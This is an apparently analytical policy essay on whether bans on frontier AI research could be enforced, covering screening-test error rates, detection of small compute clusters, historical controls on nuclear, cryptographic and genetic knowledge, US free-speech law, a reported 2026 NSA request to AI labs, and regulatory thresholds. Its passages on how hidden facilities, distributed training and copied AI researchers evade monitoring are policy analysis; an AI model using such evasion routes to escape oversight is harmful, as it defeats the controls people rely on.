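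The assumed test is probably better than any lie detector. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through a similar example with 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. Eight spies failed the polygraph, which measures bodily signs such as heart rate, but so did 1,598 loyal employees, or 16% of them. Raising the threshold for failing reduced the false alarms to 39, but then eight of the ten spies passed. The Council expected real polygraph screening to be less accurate than the example assumed.

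The value of a test depends heavily on who takes it. The table applies the same 90% and 5% to different groups:

| People tested | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 researchers, including 100 violators | 90 | 1,495 | 6% |
| The 1,585 people flagged above, with a second, independent test | 81 | 75 | 52% |
| 250 people under suspicion after tips, including 50 violators | 45 | 10 | 82% |
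| 8 million people with basic AI skills, including 100 violators | 90 | 399,995 | 0.02% |

Interviews are therefore much more useful when a tip, a payment or an unexplained purchase of chips has already narrowed the search. A second test also helps, but only if it makes mistakes for different reasons. A nervous person might fail two interviews, but a check of their code and computing records would be less likely to repeat the error. The National Research Council found no accurate follow-up test for the polygraph, and concluded that if agencies used the polygraph to screen employees at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation.

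Scher takes a similar view of lie detector tests, whose results he would use only to decide whom to investigate further. He acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for their staff. The National Research Council accepted that such tests may deter some offences and prompt some confessions. According to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), much of this usefulness may come from people's mistaken belief that the machine would catch them.

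A vague law would make interviews even less reliable. Polygraphs work better for questions about a specific event than for general ones, partly because people can't always tell whether "no" is a truthful answer to a general question. An AI researcher who doesn't know whether a procedure "dramatically" reduces the computing needed can't be sure whether they have broken the law.

### Small experiments and large facilities

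Forbidden research would be hard to detect mainly because many useful experiments need very little hardware, as Scher concedes. About half the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Scher calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find all of them around the world.

Inspectors could find some forbidden research. Cloud companies already record who rents their chips and for how long, so governments could see part of the small-scale computing this research uses if the companies shared their records. But these records would not cover machines that researchers own.

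Inspectors can reliably find only facilities much larger than the three researchers' machine. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that, without deliberate concealment, they could detect most facilities with at least 10,000 H100s, 1,250 times the size of that machine. Epoch AI finds large data centres partly by their cooling equipment, which is hard to hide from satellites. The smaller a facility is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. The 10,000-H100 estimate relies on a single study of public data, so intelligence agencies may do better. However, a government that tried hard to conceal a facility might hide even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

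*How to Catch a GPU* predicts that the search for hidden computing will be the first part of enforcing an agreement to fail as AI methods improve and dangerous work needs fewer chips. Tracking newly made chips should remain feasible for longer because few companies can make them. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of roughly 20 million AI chips to the companies that own them. The paper suggests they could also trace many of the rest, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for.

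Scher answers that a small experiment is seldom enough. Researchers who want to confirm a discovery on large models and use it to advance frontier AI need many more chips, which makes them easier to find. If they try to use a monitored data centre, the review of training runs may expose them.

This works well for established companies, because inspectors already know about their large facilities. It also works for small teams that want to build a frontier model themselves. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so a team that wanted to finish sooner would need a facility well above the minimum size that inspectors can usually find.

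It works less well for MIRI's much lower limit. The same 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, which the agreement would ban, in about three days. Far smaller facilities could therefore also break the ban, and inspectors would have to find them through sales records, tips and police work. MIRI also reports research by a colleague of Scher's showing that developers could train frontier models across many small sites, though at a high price. This would make a government or a very rich company harder to detect, but a small team couldn't afford it.

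Scher worries most about a secret, state-run data centre, where staff could invent a method, test it and use it at scale without using monitored chips. A new approach to AI that works well on a few machines would also escape detection, because nobody would need a large facility to apply it.

The need for scale also doesn't stop knowledge from spreading. Even if the three researchers can't use their procedure on a large model, they can give it away. Ten such discoveries would reduce the computing needed about a thousandfold if their effects multiplied, so dangerous models might eventually fit on hardware that inspectors can't find. A research ban could still work if such discoveries were occasionally made in secret, but not if they were made regularly.

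### AI researchers that people can copy

The methods for watching people will work less well if AI systems do much of the research, as Scher expects. A person can copy such a system in moments and run it wherever there are enough chips. Small models can even run on consumer hardware.

An AI system has no employment record to monitor, and nobody can offer it asylum. If one person directs a hundred copies of a model to do research, only that person could report the project, so the probability of a tip in the earlier example would fall from 97% to 2%.

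Inspectors would then have to pay more attention to chips and models. Scher suggests several controls:

- monitoring what users ask AI models to do, to find forbidden research
- allowing monitored chips to run only models on an approved list
- preventing companies from training models that can do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data and requiring low scores on tests of research ability
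- keeping the weights of capable models secret

All of these have serious weaknesses. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so monitoring would have to cover almost every relevant cluster to give much confidence. The closest precedent for approved lists is the software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record. Testers can show that a model is able to do research, but they can't yet prove that it is unable to. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research, so it may be too late to prevent such models from existing.

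Monitoring AI systems might meet fewer objections than monitoring people, partly for legal reasons. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the US Constitution's protection of free speech is unlikely to treat an AI model as a speaker with its own rights, but probably does protect the text that people use models to create. A system that read every request to every model would therefore still be monitoring people, including millions who had never done any AI research.

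### What enforcement would cost

Scher warns that governments could use these methods to repress political opponents, suppress lawful research or carry out excessive surveillance, and that inspections could leak secrets. Officials with good intentions could also enforce the rules badly and damage research that nobody meant to restrict. He considers whistleblower programmes minimally invasive, but says some other methods would need extremely careful safeguards.

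The measures Scher lists for declared organisations could change a lot for researchers who had done nothing wrong. They might have to register their plans in advance and submit papers for review before publication. Software could record what they did on their work computers, and the strictest option would have them work in secure rooms without their phones. Scher doesn't recommend using every method at once, and he points out that corporate and government employers already use similar software. But much of AI research has developed through public papers and shared code, and the field would probably lose people under these conditions. The National Academies warned that even polygraph screening could lead skilled staff to leave government laboratories for fear of being falsely accused.

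American courts might not allow some of this. Mark and Scher call a system that classifies AI research and blocks its publication a "classic prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A government would find it hard to prove that a procedure that halves the computing needed for a small model poses such a threat.

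Scher's main safeguard is to have a program search the code or chip records, with a person looking only when the program finds something suspicious. This would protect privacy better than having inspectors read everything, but the program could make many mistakes. If a company ran 10,000 experiments a week and the program wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would still have to examine 100 lawful experiments a week. An official from a researcher's home country could sit in on interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors, but would offer little protection to a researcher who feared that government.

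The burden of monitoring also depends on how many people the government tries to watch. Monitoring the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies would be intrusive, but they work for known employers and can get legal advice. To catch every small team, a government would also have to monitor students, hobbyists and engineers in other fields. With 8 million people under surveillance, the screening test above would flag about 4,400 innocent people for each violator it caught, and it would still miss ten of the hundred violators.

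## What earlier controls on research and technical knowledge achieved

Governments have often tried to control what researchers do or publish, and both sides of the AI debate can find support in that history. *If Anyone Builds It* refers to nuclear secrecy and secret patents in its notes on Article VIII, while critics can point to the collapse of US controls on encryption software. The most useful cases involve a few people who had an idea and needed little equipment to develop or share it.

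### Nuclear weapon designs

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a whole field of knowledge secret. Information about designing nuclear weapons, producing the uranium and plutonium that go into them, or using those materials to generate power is "restricted data" unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment someone works it out, even if that person has no security clearance and used only public sources. A 1954 revision let the government share some of the data with private companies so that a civilian nuclear industry could develop. People who pass on restricted data can go to prison, and the government can ask a court to stop them in advance. A comparable AI law would make the three researchers' ten pages of notes secret as soon as they wrote them.

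The government tested this power in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons factories. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print his article, but federal judge Robert Warren ordered it not to. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner.

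The order held for about six months. In September 1979 a Madison newspaper printed much of the same information in a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared that November. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the "born secret" rule is compatible with free speech.

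An earlier experiment had suggested that secrecy would not keep a capable team from designing a bomb. From 1964 to 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California had young physicists with no weapons experience try to design a nuclear weapon without any secret information. Three took part, with no more than two working at a time. When they wanted to test a component, they described the test, and the laboratory's experts told them what would have happened. In under three years, they produced a design that the experts considered workable.

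Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and no private group has. A design is useless without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Secrecy probably slowed some countries down, especially over details that take years of testing to discover, but the shortage of these materials seems to have mattered more. Chips are a partial equivalent of these materials for frontier training runs, but not for the small experiments that produce new methods.

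### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to anyone who seeks a US patent. If a defence agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts for a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. Inventors who disobey risk up to two years in prison and lose their claim to the patent. Those who obey can ask for compensation.

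About 6,000 patent secrecy orders were in force in 2022, up from a little over 5,000 in 2010, according to Patent Office figures that the Federation of American Scientists obtained. The office typically issues around a hundred new orders a year and receives roughly 600,000 applications. In most years, only a minority of the new orders apply to private inventors without government funding. Over the decades, hundreds of orders have covered cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes.

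The government imposed some of the cryptography orders on very small teams. In 1978 Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle received one for a cheap device that scrambled telephone calls, and the government lifted the order after about six months of bad publicity. In January 1987 the US Army obtained an order against Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir of Israel's Weizmann Institute, who had found a way for people to prove their identity without revealing any secret information. They had already lectured on the method in several countries, and the government withdrew the order within days.

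These cases may make the law look less effective than it is, because the public hears mainly about the orders that inventors fight. Thousands of others may have worked without attracting attention. But the Act depends on inventors applying for a patent. If the three researchers posted their procedure online instead, no patent examiner would see it first.

### Cryptography papers

Until the 1970s, government agencies did most of the serious work on codes. When university researchers began to publish important results, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, looked for a way to review their papers. Justice Department lawyers advised in 1978 that requiring an export licence for such papers would be unconstitutional.

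The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group with members from universities and the NSA recommended that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The agency could suggest changes, but authors didn't have to accept them. One member, George Davida, dissented. He had received a secrecy order for his own encryption device three years earlier.

Some researchers cooperated, and the NSA occasionally asked for changes. Others ignored the system, and it gradually fell out of use. Its weakness became obvious in 1989, when one person's refusal was enough to defeat a request. Xerox had sent the agency a paper by Xerox researcher Ralph Merkle, and the agency had asked the company not to publish it. Someone with a copy passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it online.

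Secrecy lasted much longer when a single organisation knew of a discovery and wanted to keep it to itself. In the early 1970s, researchers at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the invention secret until 1997, but American academics had found the same ideas by 1977. IBM employees discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack codes, by 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Academics published the technique about 16 years later.

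Delays of this length would matter for AI mainly if they covered many methods at once. Suppose training efficiency triples each year and outsiders learn of every improvement four years late. They would need 3^4, or 81, times as much computing as insiders to get the same result. If the three researchers' procedure were the only secret, outsiders would need twice as much.

### Encryption software

US export law treated encryption software as a weapon until 1996. Anyone who wanted to send a strong encryption program abroad, or post it where foreigners could download it, needed a licence. Companies could easily get permission to export products with short keys. A 40-bit key, a common limit at the time, has about a trillion possible values, so an attacker can break it by trying them all. In 1995 a French student broke one this way in eight days with around 120 computers.

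These controls had some effect on large companies. Netscape, for example, sold a strong version of its web browser in the United States and a weak one abroad. The controls had much less effect on individuals. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread around the world. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without charging him. The rules did not cover books, so his supporters printed the program's source code in a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages into a computer.

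Businesses also wanted strong encryption for online shopping and banking, and American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. In January 2000 the government let people post encryption source code online if they notified officials. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could break into supposedly secure connections to many websites because the sites still accepted the weak keys used to comply with the old export rules.

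Encryption is probably the closest precedent for a rule on AI algorithms, since one person with a computer could write, test and copy the restricted software. It supports the critics' claim that determined individuals will evade such a rule. But the controls delayed strong encryption in popular products for several years, which is roughly the partial success that supporters of AI research restrictions hope for. The big difference is that a stolen or smuggled copy of PGP worked perfectly on a home computer, while a new method for training frontier models still needs a large data centre.

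### Gene splicing

The best-known success in controlling research came in biology. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because the group feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions.

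The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines banned a few experiments and assigned the others to one of four levels of laboratory containment. Each university had to set up a committee to review projects. The guidelines were not a criminal law, but a university that ignored them could lose its NIH money, including money for unrelated work. Most companies followed them voluntarily. The NIH relaxed the rules as experience showed that the risks were lower than scientists had feared, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

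The funding rule also gave the NIH a way to punish violations. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an early form of gene therapy on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. He lost some of his grants and had to resign as head of his division, though he kept working as a scientist. These penalties did not require a prosecutor to prove a crime.

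This was easier than an AI research ban would be because few laboratories had the necessary enzymes and skills in 1974, and nearly all depended on public money. Scientists also had a specific danger in mind and expected a short delay. MIRI's agreement could last for decades, and the largest AI developers pay for their own research. A condition on public grants would reach many university researchers, but not the three in the earlier example, who can pay $2,700 themselves.

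### Gene-edited babies

Scientists in many countries had agreed that nobody should yet create babies from edited embryos, but a small team led by He Jiankui, a biologist in Shenzhen, did so. China's health and science ministries had guidelines against implanting such embryos, with no clear criminal penalty for breaking them. The team recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to try to make the children resistant to the virus. Twin girls were born in 2018, and a third child in 2019.

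Nobody stopped the project in time. Several American scientists knew of He's plans, and some tried to talk him out of them, but none raised a public alarm. The project became public in November 2018, when a journalist found documents in a public register of medical trials just before He planned to announce his results. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that He and two colleagues had forged an ethics approval, and convicted them of practising medicine illegally. He received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, and his colleagues received shorter sentences. China then added a specific offence to its criminal law.

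Although the punishment may have deterred others, it came after the harm. That may be acceptable when a violation puts three children at terrible risk, but it would be no use against a catastrophe that a single hidden AI team could cause. The case also weakens the hope that insiders will report forbidden work, because people outside the team knew and hesitated, even though almost everyone in the field opposed the experiment. An AI team would also be harder to notice, since it would need no patients, clinics or trial records.

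### What American courts protect

A US research ban would face an obstacle that He's prosecutors did not, the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which ban speech in advance. Judge Warren's order to *The Progressive* was one, and so is a rule requiring scientists to get an official's permission to publish. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

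A law that made it a crime to publish certain algorithms would work differently, because it would punish people after they published. But it would still restrict papers based on their content, and courts usually allow such laws only if they serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than necessary.

Two cases about encryption extended some of this protection to software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption method both as a paper and as source code, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel found that programmers use source code to express scientific ideas. It held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline or proper court review. The appeals court withdrew this decision so that more judges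 could rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, and the courts never settled the constitutional question.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but returned his case to the lower court to consider the relaxed rules.

Neither ruling prevents the government from regulating code. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech, but reasoned that the government could restrict what the program did when someone ran it, as long as the rule was not aimed at the ideas. A legislator could make the same argument about a training procedure. An opponent could reply that a research ban is aimed at the idea, because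 its purpose is to stop people from learning a better method.

For the three researchers, the position is roughly this:

| What they want to do | How US courts would probably see it | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Publish their ten pages | Protected speech, and a ban in advance would very rarely survive | Whether evidence of a catastrophic danger would be enough |
| Post the training code | Speech that also does something | How much weight the function gets; the Supreme Court has not decided |
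| Post a trained model's weights | Possibly speech, but people can't read billions of numbers as they read code | Almost everything |
| Run experiments | Mostly conduct, which the government can regulate for safety | Whether a ban meant to suppress the resulting knowledge is different |
| Teach the method to others | Protected speech | How far national security can justify an exception |

The Supreme Court has allowed at least one restriction on teaching. In 2010 it upheld a law against giving training or expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even if the advice concerned peaceful activities. But that law covered help to named organisations, while the teaching ban in MIRI's Article VIII would apply regardless of who was being taught.

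The government has more power over people who agree to restrictions. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a contract that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review. AI companies already require their staff to keep methods secret for commercial reasons, and a government could make similar contracts a condition of access to classified work. However, funding research does not give the government unlimited control over it. In 1991 a federal court struck down a contract clause that would have let the NIH stop Stanford researchers from publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart.

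### How export rules treat published research

American export rules avoid many of these conflicts by exempting research that people intend to publish. In 1985 President Reagan directed that the results of federally funded "fundamental research" remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government classify them if it needed secrecy. Export regulations now apply a similar principle to research in science, engineering and mathematics if the results are ordinarily shared with other researchers and the team has not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or security reasons. Published information is generally exempt too.

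The three researchers could therefore post their procedure for the whole world to see. If they planned to keep it secret and sell it to one foreign company, the exemption would not apply, and they would have to check whether any export control covered the technology. This makes sense for protecting open science while controlling trade secrets, but a regulator trying to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading would want the reverse.

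The US government kept the exemption for public information when it tried to control AI models themselves. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it did not cover models whose weights anyone could download. The next administration dropped the rule in May 2025. China's draft export list also exempts technology that is already public.

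Other legal systems give governments more power to restrict speech and research. The European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on speech that are lawful and necessary for purposes such as national security, and judges weigh each restriction against its aim. Germany's constitution explicitly protects scientific research, but the state can restrict it to protect other constitutional values, including human life. Britain's export control law limits ministers' power to interfere with ordinary scientific communication, but lets them interfere when they consider it necessary. China's constitution also mentions freedom of research, but Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating it.

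In an unusual case, the Netherlands applied an export rule to a scientific paper. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered a bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government insisted that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one in 2012. A Dutch court later agreed with the government, but an appeals court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds. The paper came out, but an official could lawfully have delayed it. An American court might well have forbidden such a delay.

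### The NSA's request to AI companies

The NSA turned its attention back to cryptography research in 2026, this time because AI models were doing it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google, told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Private talks had begun in the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

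On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave any further work to a small, separate team that coordinated closely with the agency. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the *Financial Times* reported the same request, that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied it, and that OpenAI had reportedly isolated its cryptography research before the request.

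The companies confirmed the discoveries two days later, but not the request. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had already confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

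According to the statement, the companies have limited access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They do not announce a pause, and they defend testing their models' cryptographic abilities on the grounds that it gives defenders time to act. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reported that this appeared to confirm that the tests were continuing.

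VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. A company could have stopped looking for new attacks but kept testing what each model can do, which would fit both the reported request and the joint statement. Outsiders cannot tell what each company did, because the restrictions that keep the findings from attackers also hide the work from everyone else.

No published order or law seems to have forced the companies to cooperate, but the request was slightly less voluntary than the NSA's review of papers in the 1980s. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that wants to release its next model has a good reason to stay on good terms with the NSA. *The world is not ending*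 (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also reminded the companies of commitments they had made in the White House Accord.

### Disclosure and discovery

The companies' statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, which gives people time to repair systems before attackers learn how to break them, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust a code only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but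 her argument also fits the history of public-key cryptography.

The new findings support her point about containment, since two companies made such discoveries separately within months, and other developers with similar models may soon do the same. But her argument is weaker if research creates the danger as well as revealing it. A flaw in a code exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and defenders can fix it once they know about it. Finding a more efficient way to train AI lets more people build powerful systems, and defenders have no comparable fix.

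Careful disclosure is also difficult. According to Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers another set of results in November, on a theoretical attack against some post-quantum codes. This resembled the voluntary review of the 1980s, except that the company chose the reviewers. Anthropic also sent drafts to the US government, according to thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, who said he had received a briefing on Anthropic's paper, posted a scrambled version of the paper's title. Someone unscrambled it the next morning, and Anthropic released the papers that evening.

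The attack in those papers was not practical, and some mathematicians complained that weeks of secrecy had caused needless alarm. Thezvi defends Anthropic's caution, partly because more serious discoveries were being kept private at the time. Still, a single hint from someone who knew of the paper revealed its title before the company released it.

### Where controls had the most effect

Controls had the most lasting effect when using the knowledge required something scarce. Nuclear designs leaked, but the shortage of uranium and plutonium kept most countries from building a bomb. Encryption required nothing scarce, so one published copy was enough to make the controls on it largely ineffective. AI falls between the two, and it moves closer to encryption as methods improve and models need fewer chips.

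Control over funding worked well for gene splicing, because a scientist who lost NIH support could seldom replace it. It would have less effect on AI, because most of the methods in Barnett's catalogue came from companies and many of the experiments were cheap. Investors and cloud companies might have some of the same influence over start-ups, but the three researchers don't need an investor and could buy their own machine.

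Having few places to supervise also helped. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The NSA could make its request in 2026 by contacting two or three companies, whereas the export rules of the 1990s applied to every programmer with an internet connection. If open models become able to find the same weaknesses, the NSA will again have to deal with a large number of people instead of a few companies.

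Shared norms made formal enforcement less important. Biologists observed the 1974 pause because their own leaders had proposed it and most of the field thought it reasonable. Cryptographers never agreed that the NSA should review their work, and AI researchers disagree about whether better algorithms are dangerous at all. He Jiankui's experiment shows that even a strong norm can fail to stop one team, so norms are better at reducing forbidden work than at preventing it entirely.

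These cases are too few to separate the influence of each feature, and several features often occurred together. Secrets that never came out are also missing from the record. The known cases suggest that controls on knowledge can sometimes delay its spread by months or years, and that the value of a delay depends on how people use it. Internet companies can use even a few months to replace vulnerable codes. Supporters of an AI research ban want time to solve alignment, which may take decades. Only the controls on nuclear weapons have lasted that long with much success.

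## Which thresholds would reach a small team and could be enforced

Every rule on AI has a trigger, a fact about a team, its model or its equipment that makes a legal duty apply. Examples are a training run above 10^25 FLOP or annual revenue above $500 million. Much of the dispute over small teams is about whether any trigger could cover them without also covering far more people than a government can supervise. Legislators can test a proposed trigger for this problem before passing a law.

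### What an enforceable trigger needs

A good trigger would meet five requirements:

1. Officials can observe it before any harm occurs.
2. Someone outside the organisation can measure it.
3. Avoiding it costs more than obeying the rule.
4. It covers few enough people or companies for officials to supervise.
5. Officials can adjust it as methods improve.

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to check when the quantity used in a threshold becomes known and whether outsiders can verify it. As a warning, they cite New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which let employers decide for themselves whether it covered them. Very few published the audits it required. It also matters how hard a threshold is to avoid, because a company will readily rename a project to escape a rule but won't turn away $500 million of business.

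None of the usual triggers meets all five requirements:

| Trigger | Known before harm? | Measurable from outside? | Costly to avoid? | Few enough to supervise? | Adjustable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training starts | Roughly, for large runs | Less so as other techniques improve | Yes at 10^26 FLOP, for now | Yes |
| Hardware held | Yes | Yes for large sites, no for small ones | Yes for large sites | Yes at 10,000 chips, no at 16 | Yes |
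| Research spending | Yes, from budgets | Only with access to the accounts | Fairly | Yes at $1 billion a year | Yes, and seldom necessary |
| Revenue | Often too late | Yes, from accounts and tax records | Yes | Yes at $500 million a year | Yes, and seldom necessary |
| Tested capability | Only after some training | Yes, if testers have access to the model | Not if developers choose the tests | Not once open models pass the test | Yes, with new tests |
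| Automation of AI research | Only once it is under way | No | No | No | Not without an agreed measure |

Compute is the most common trigger, but officials still depend on developers to report it honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the European, American and British systems all relied on companies' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

Outside estimates of training compute are rough. By about mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, but it rated only nine of these estimates as high-precision. It thought another 22 models were below that threshold but could not rule out that they were above it. When a company had disclosed too little, Epoch AI sometimes inferred the compute from the model's test scores. On models whose training compute was known, this method was off by a factor of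 2.2 on average. Such estimates can help an official decide which companies to question, but they can't prove a violation near the threshold.

A tamper-proof meter inside each chip would give officials better evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to contain one. Even if the work began now, officials could not rely on such meters before about mid-2032.

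### Five teams and six triggers

These five invented teams differ in what they have and what they do:

- two academics who own eight H100s and have a new training method
- a start-up of 30 people that has raised $1 billion, spends $300 million a year on research, has no revenue and has just completed a training run slightly above 10^25 FLOP
- ten people who are building a research assistant on a large company's model, which they use through the company's paid service
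- eight people who study training methods inside a large laboratory
- six people who download an open model and retrain it for a month on eight rented H100s

The table applies one plausible version of each trigger to them:

| Trigger | Two academics | Start-up | Ten using a company's model | Eight in a large laboratory | Six modifying an open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run above 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | No | Yes, through their employer | Probably not |
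| More than 16 H100s | No | Yes, or its cloud company | No | Yes, through their employer | No |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | No | No | No | Yes, through their employer | No |
| Revenue above $500 million a year | No | No | No | Yes, through their employer | No |
| A system within a year of the best in general tests | No | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| AI leads a quarter of the research | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

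The start-up falls outside both financial tests. It has no customers, so it falls below a revenue threshold. It has raised $1 billion in total but spends less than a third of that each year, so it also falls below a spending threshold. It has little need to spend faster, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the final run took the same share of research computing as at OpenAI in 2024, all the computing would cost about $150 million. One real example of such a company is Inflection AI, a start-up that reported 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, a model on Epoch AI's list.

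The European threshold would cover this start-up, but the American laws would not, because they begin at 10^26 operations. The run would take about 3,000 H100s for 100 days. If the start-up rented those chips, a hardware rule that places the duty on whoever holds them would apply to the cloud company instead.

A capability threshold could cover a ten-person team from its first day, even if the team has trained nothing and only uses a large company's model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. It bases the definition on what a system can do because compute and money are only proxies for that. A product built on a leading model has most of the model's abilities, so it meets the definition too. The paper is mainly concerned with audits of the leading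 developers, and a legislator who borrowed its definition would need to exempt companies that only build on other people's models.

Whether a compute rule covers the six people with an open model depends on whether it counts the original developer's compute as well as their own. Their month of work uses less than 10^22 FLOP. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which these six could never afford for a frontier model.

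The federal bill is less clear. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, counts toward the total both the original training run and any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the original run counts even when a different company did it, six people with one rented machine could become frontier developers by retraining a large enough open model. A court might well reject this reading, but the sponsors could settle the question with one sentence.

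The eight people in the large laboratory may be working on the same method as the two academics, but every threshold based on money or hardware covers the laboratory and not the academics. Companies produced most of the methods in Barnett's catalogue, which makes this gap less important. But covering the laboratory may change little for the eight people, since most current duties concern finished models and company procedures.

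Only the automation trigger might cover the academics, if they let an AI system run many of their experiments. Unfortunately, outsiders can't measure it.

### What happens when the threshold falls

Lowering the compute threshold is the obvious way to cover more small teams. Two forecasts show how quickly the number of covered models would grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the world's AI computing power and divided it among models of different sizes. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year.

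| Threshold | Models above it in spring 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 2 | About 30 by the start of 2027, 45 to 148 by the end of 2028, and more than 200 by the start of 2030 |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 | None |

The forecasts are uncertain. Epoch AI's cautious scenario gave about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP for the start of 2027, and its aggressive scenario gave about 80. The figures count models, and a single company may release several. Kumar and Manning note that European or American rules would not apply to models available only in, for example, China, but might apply to companies that modify someone else's model.

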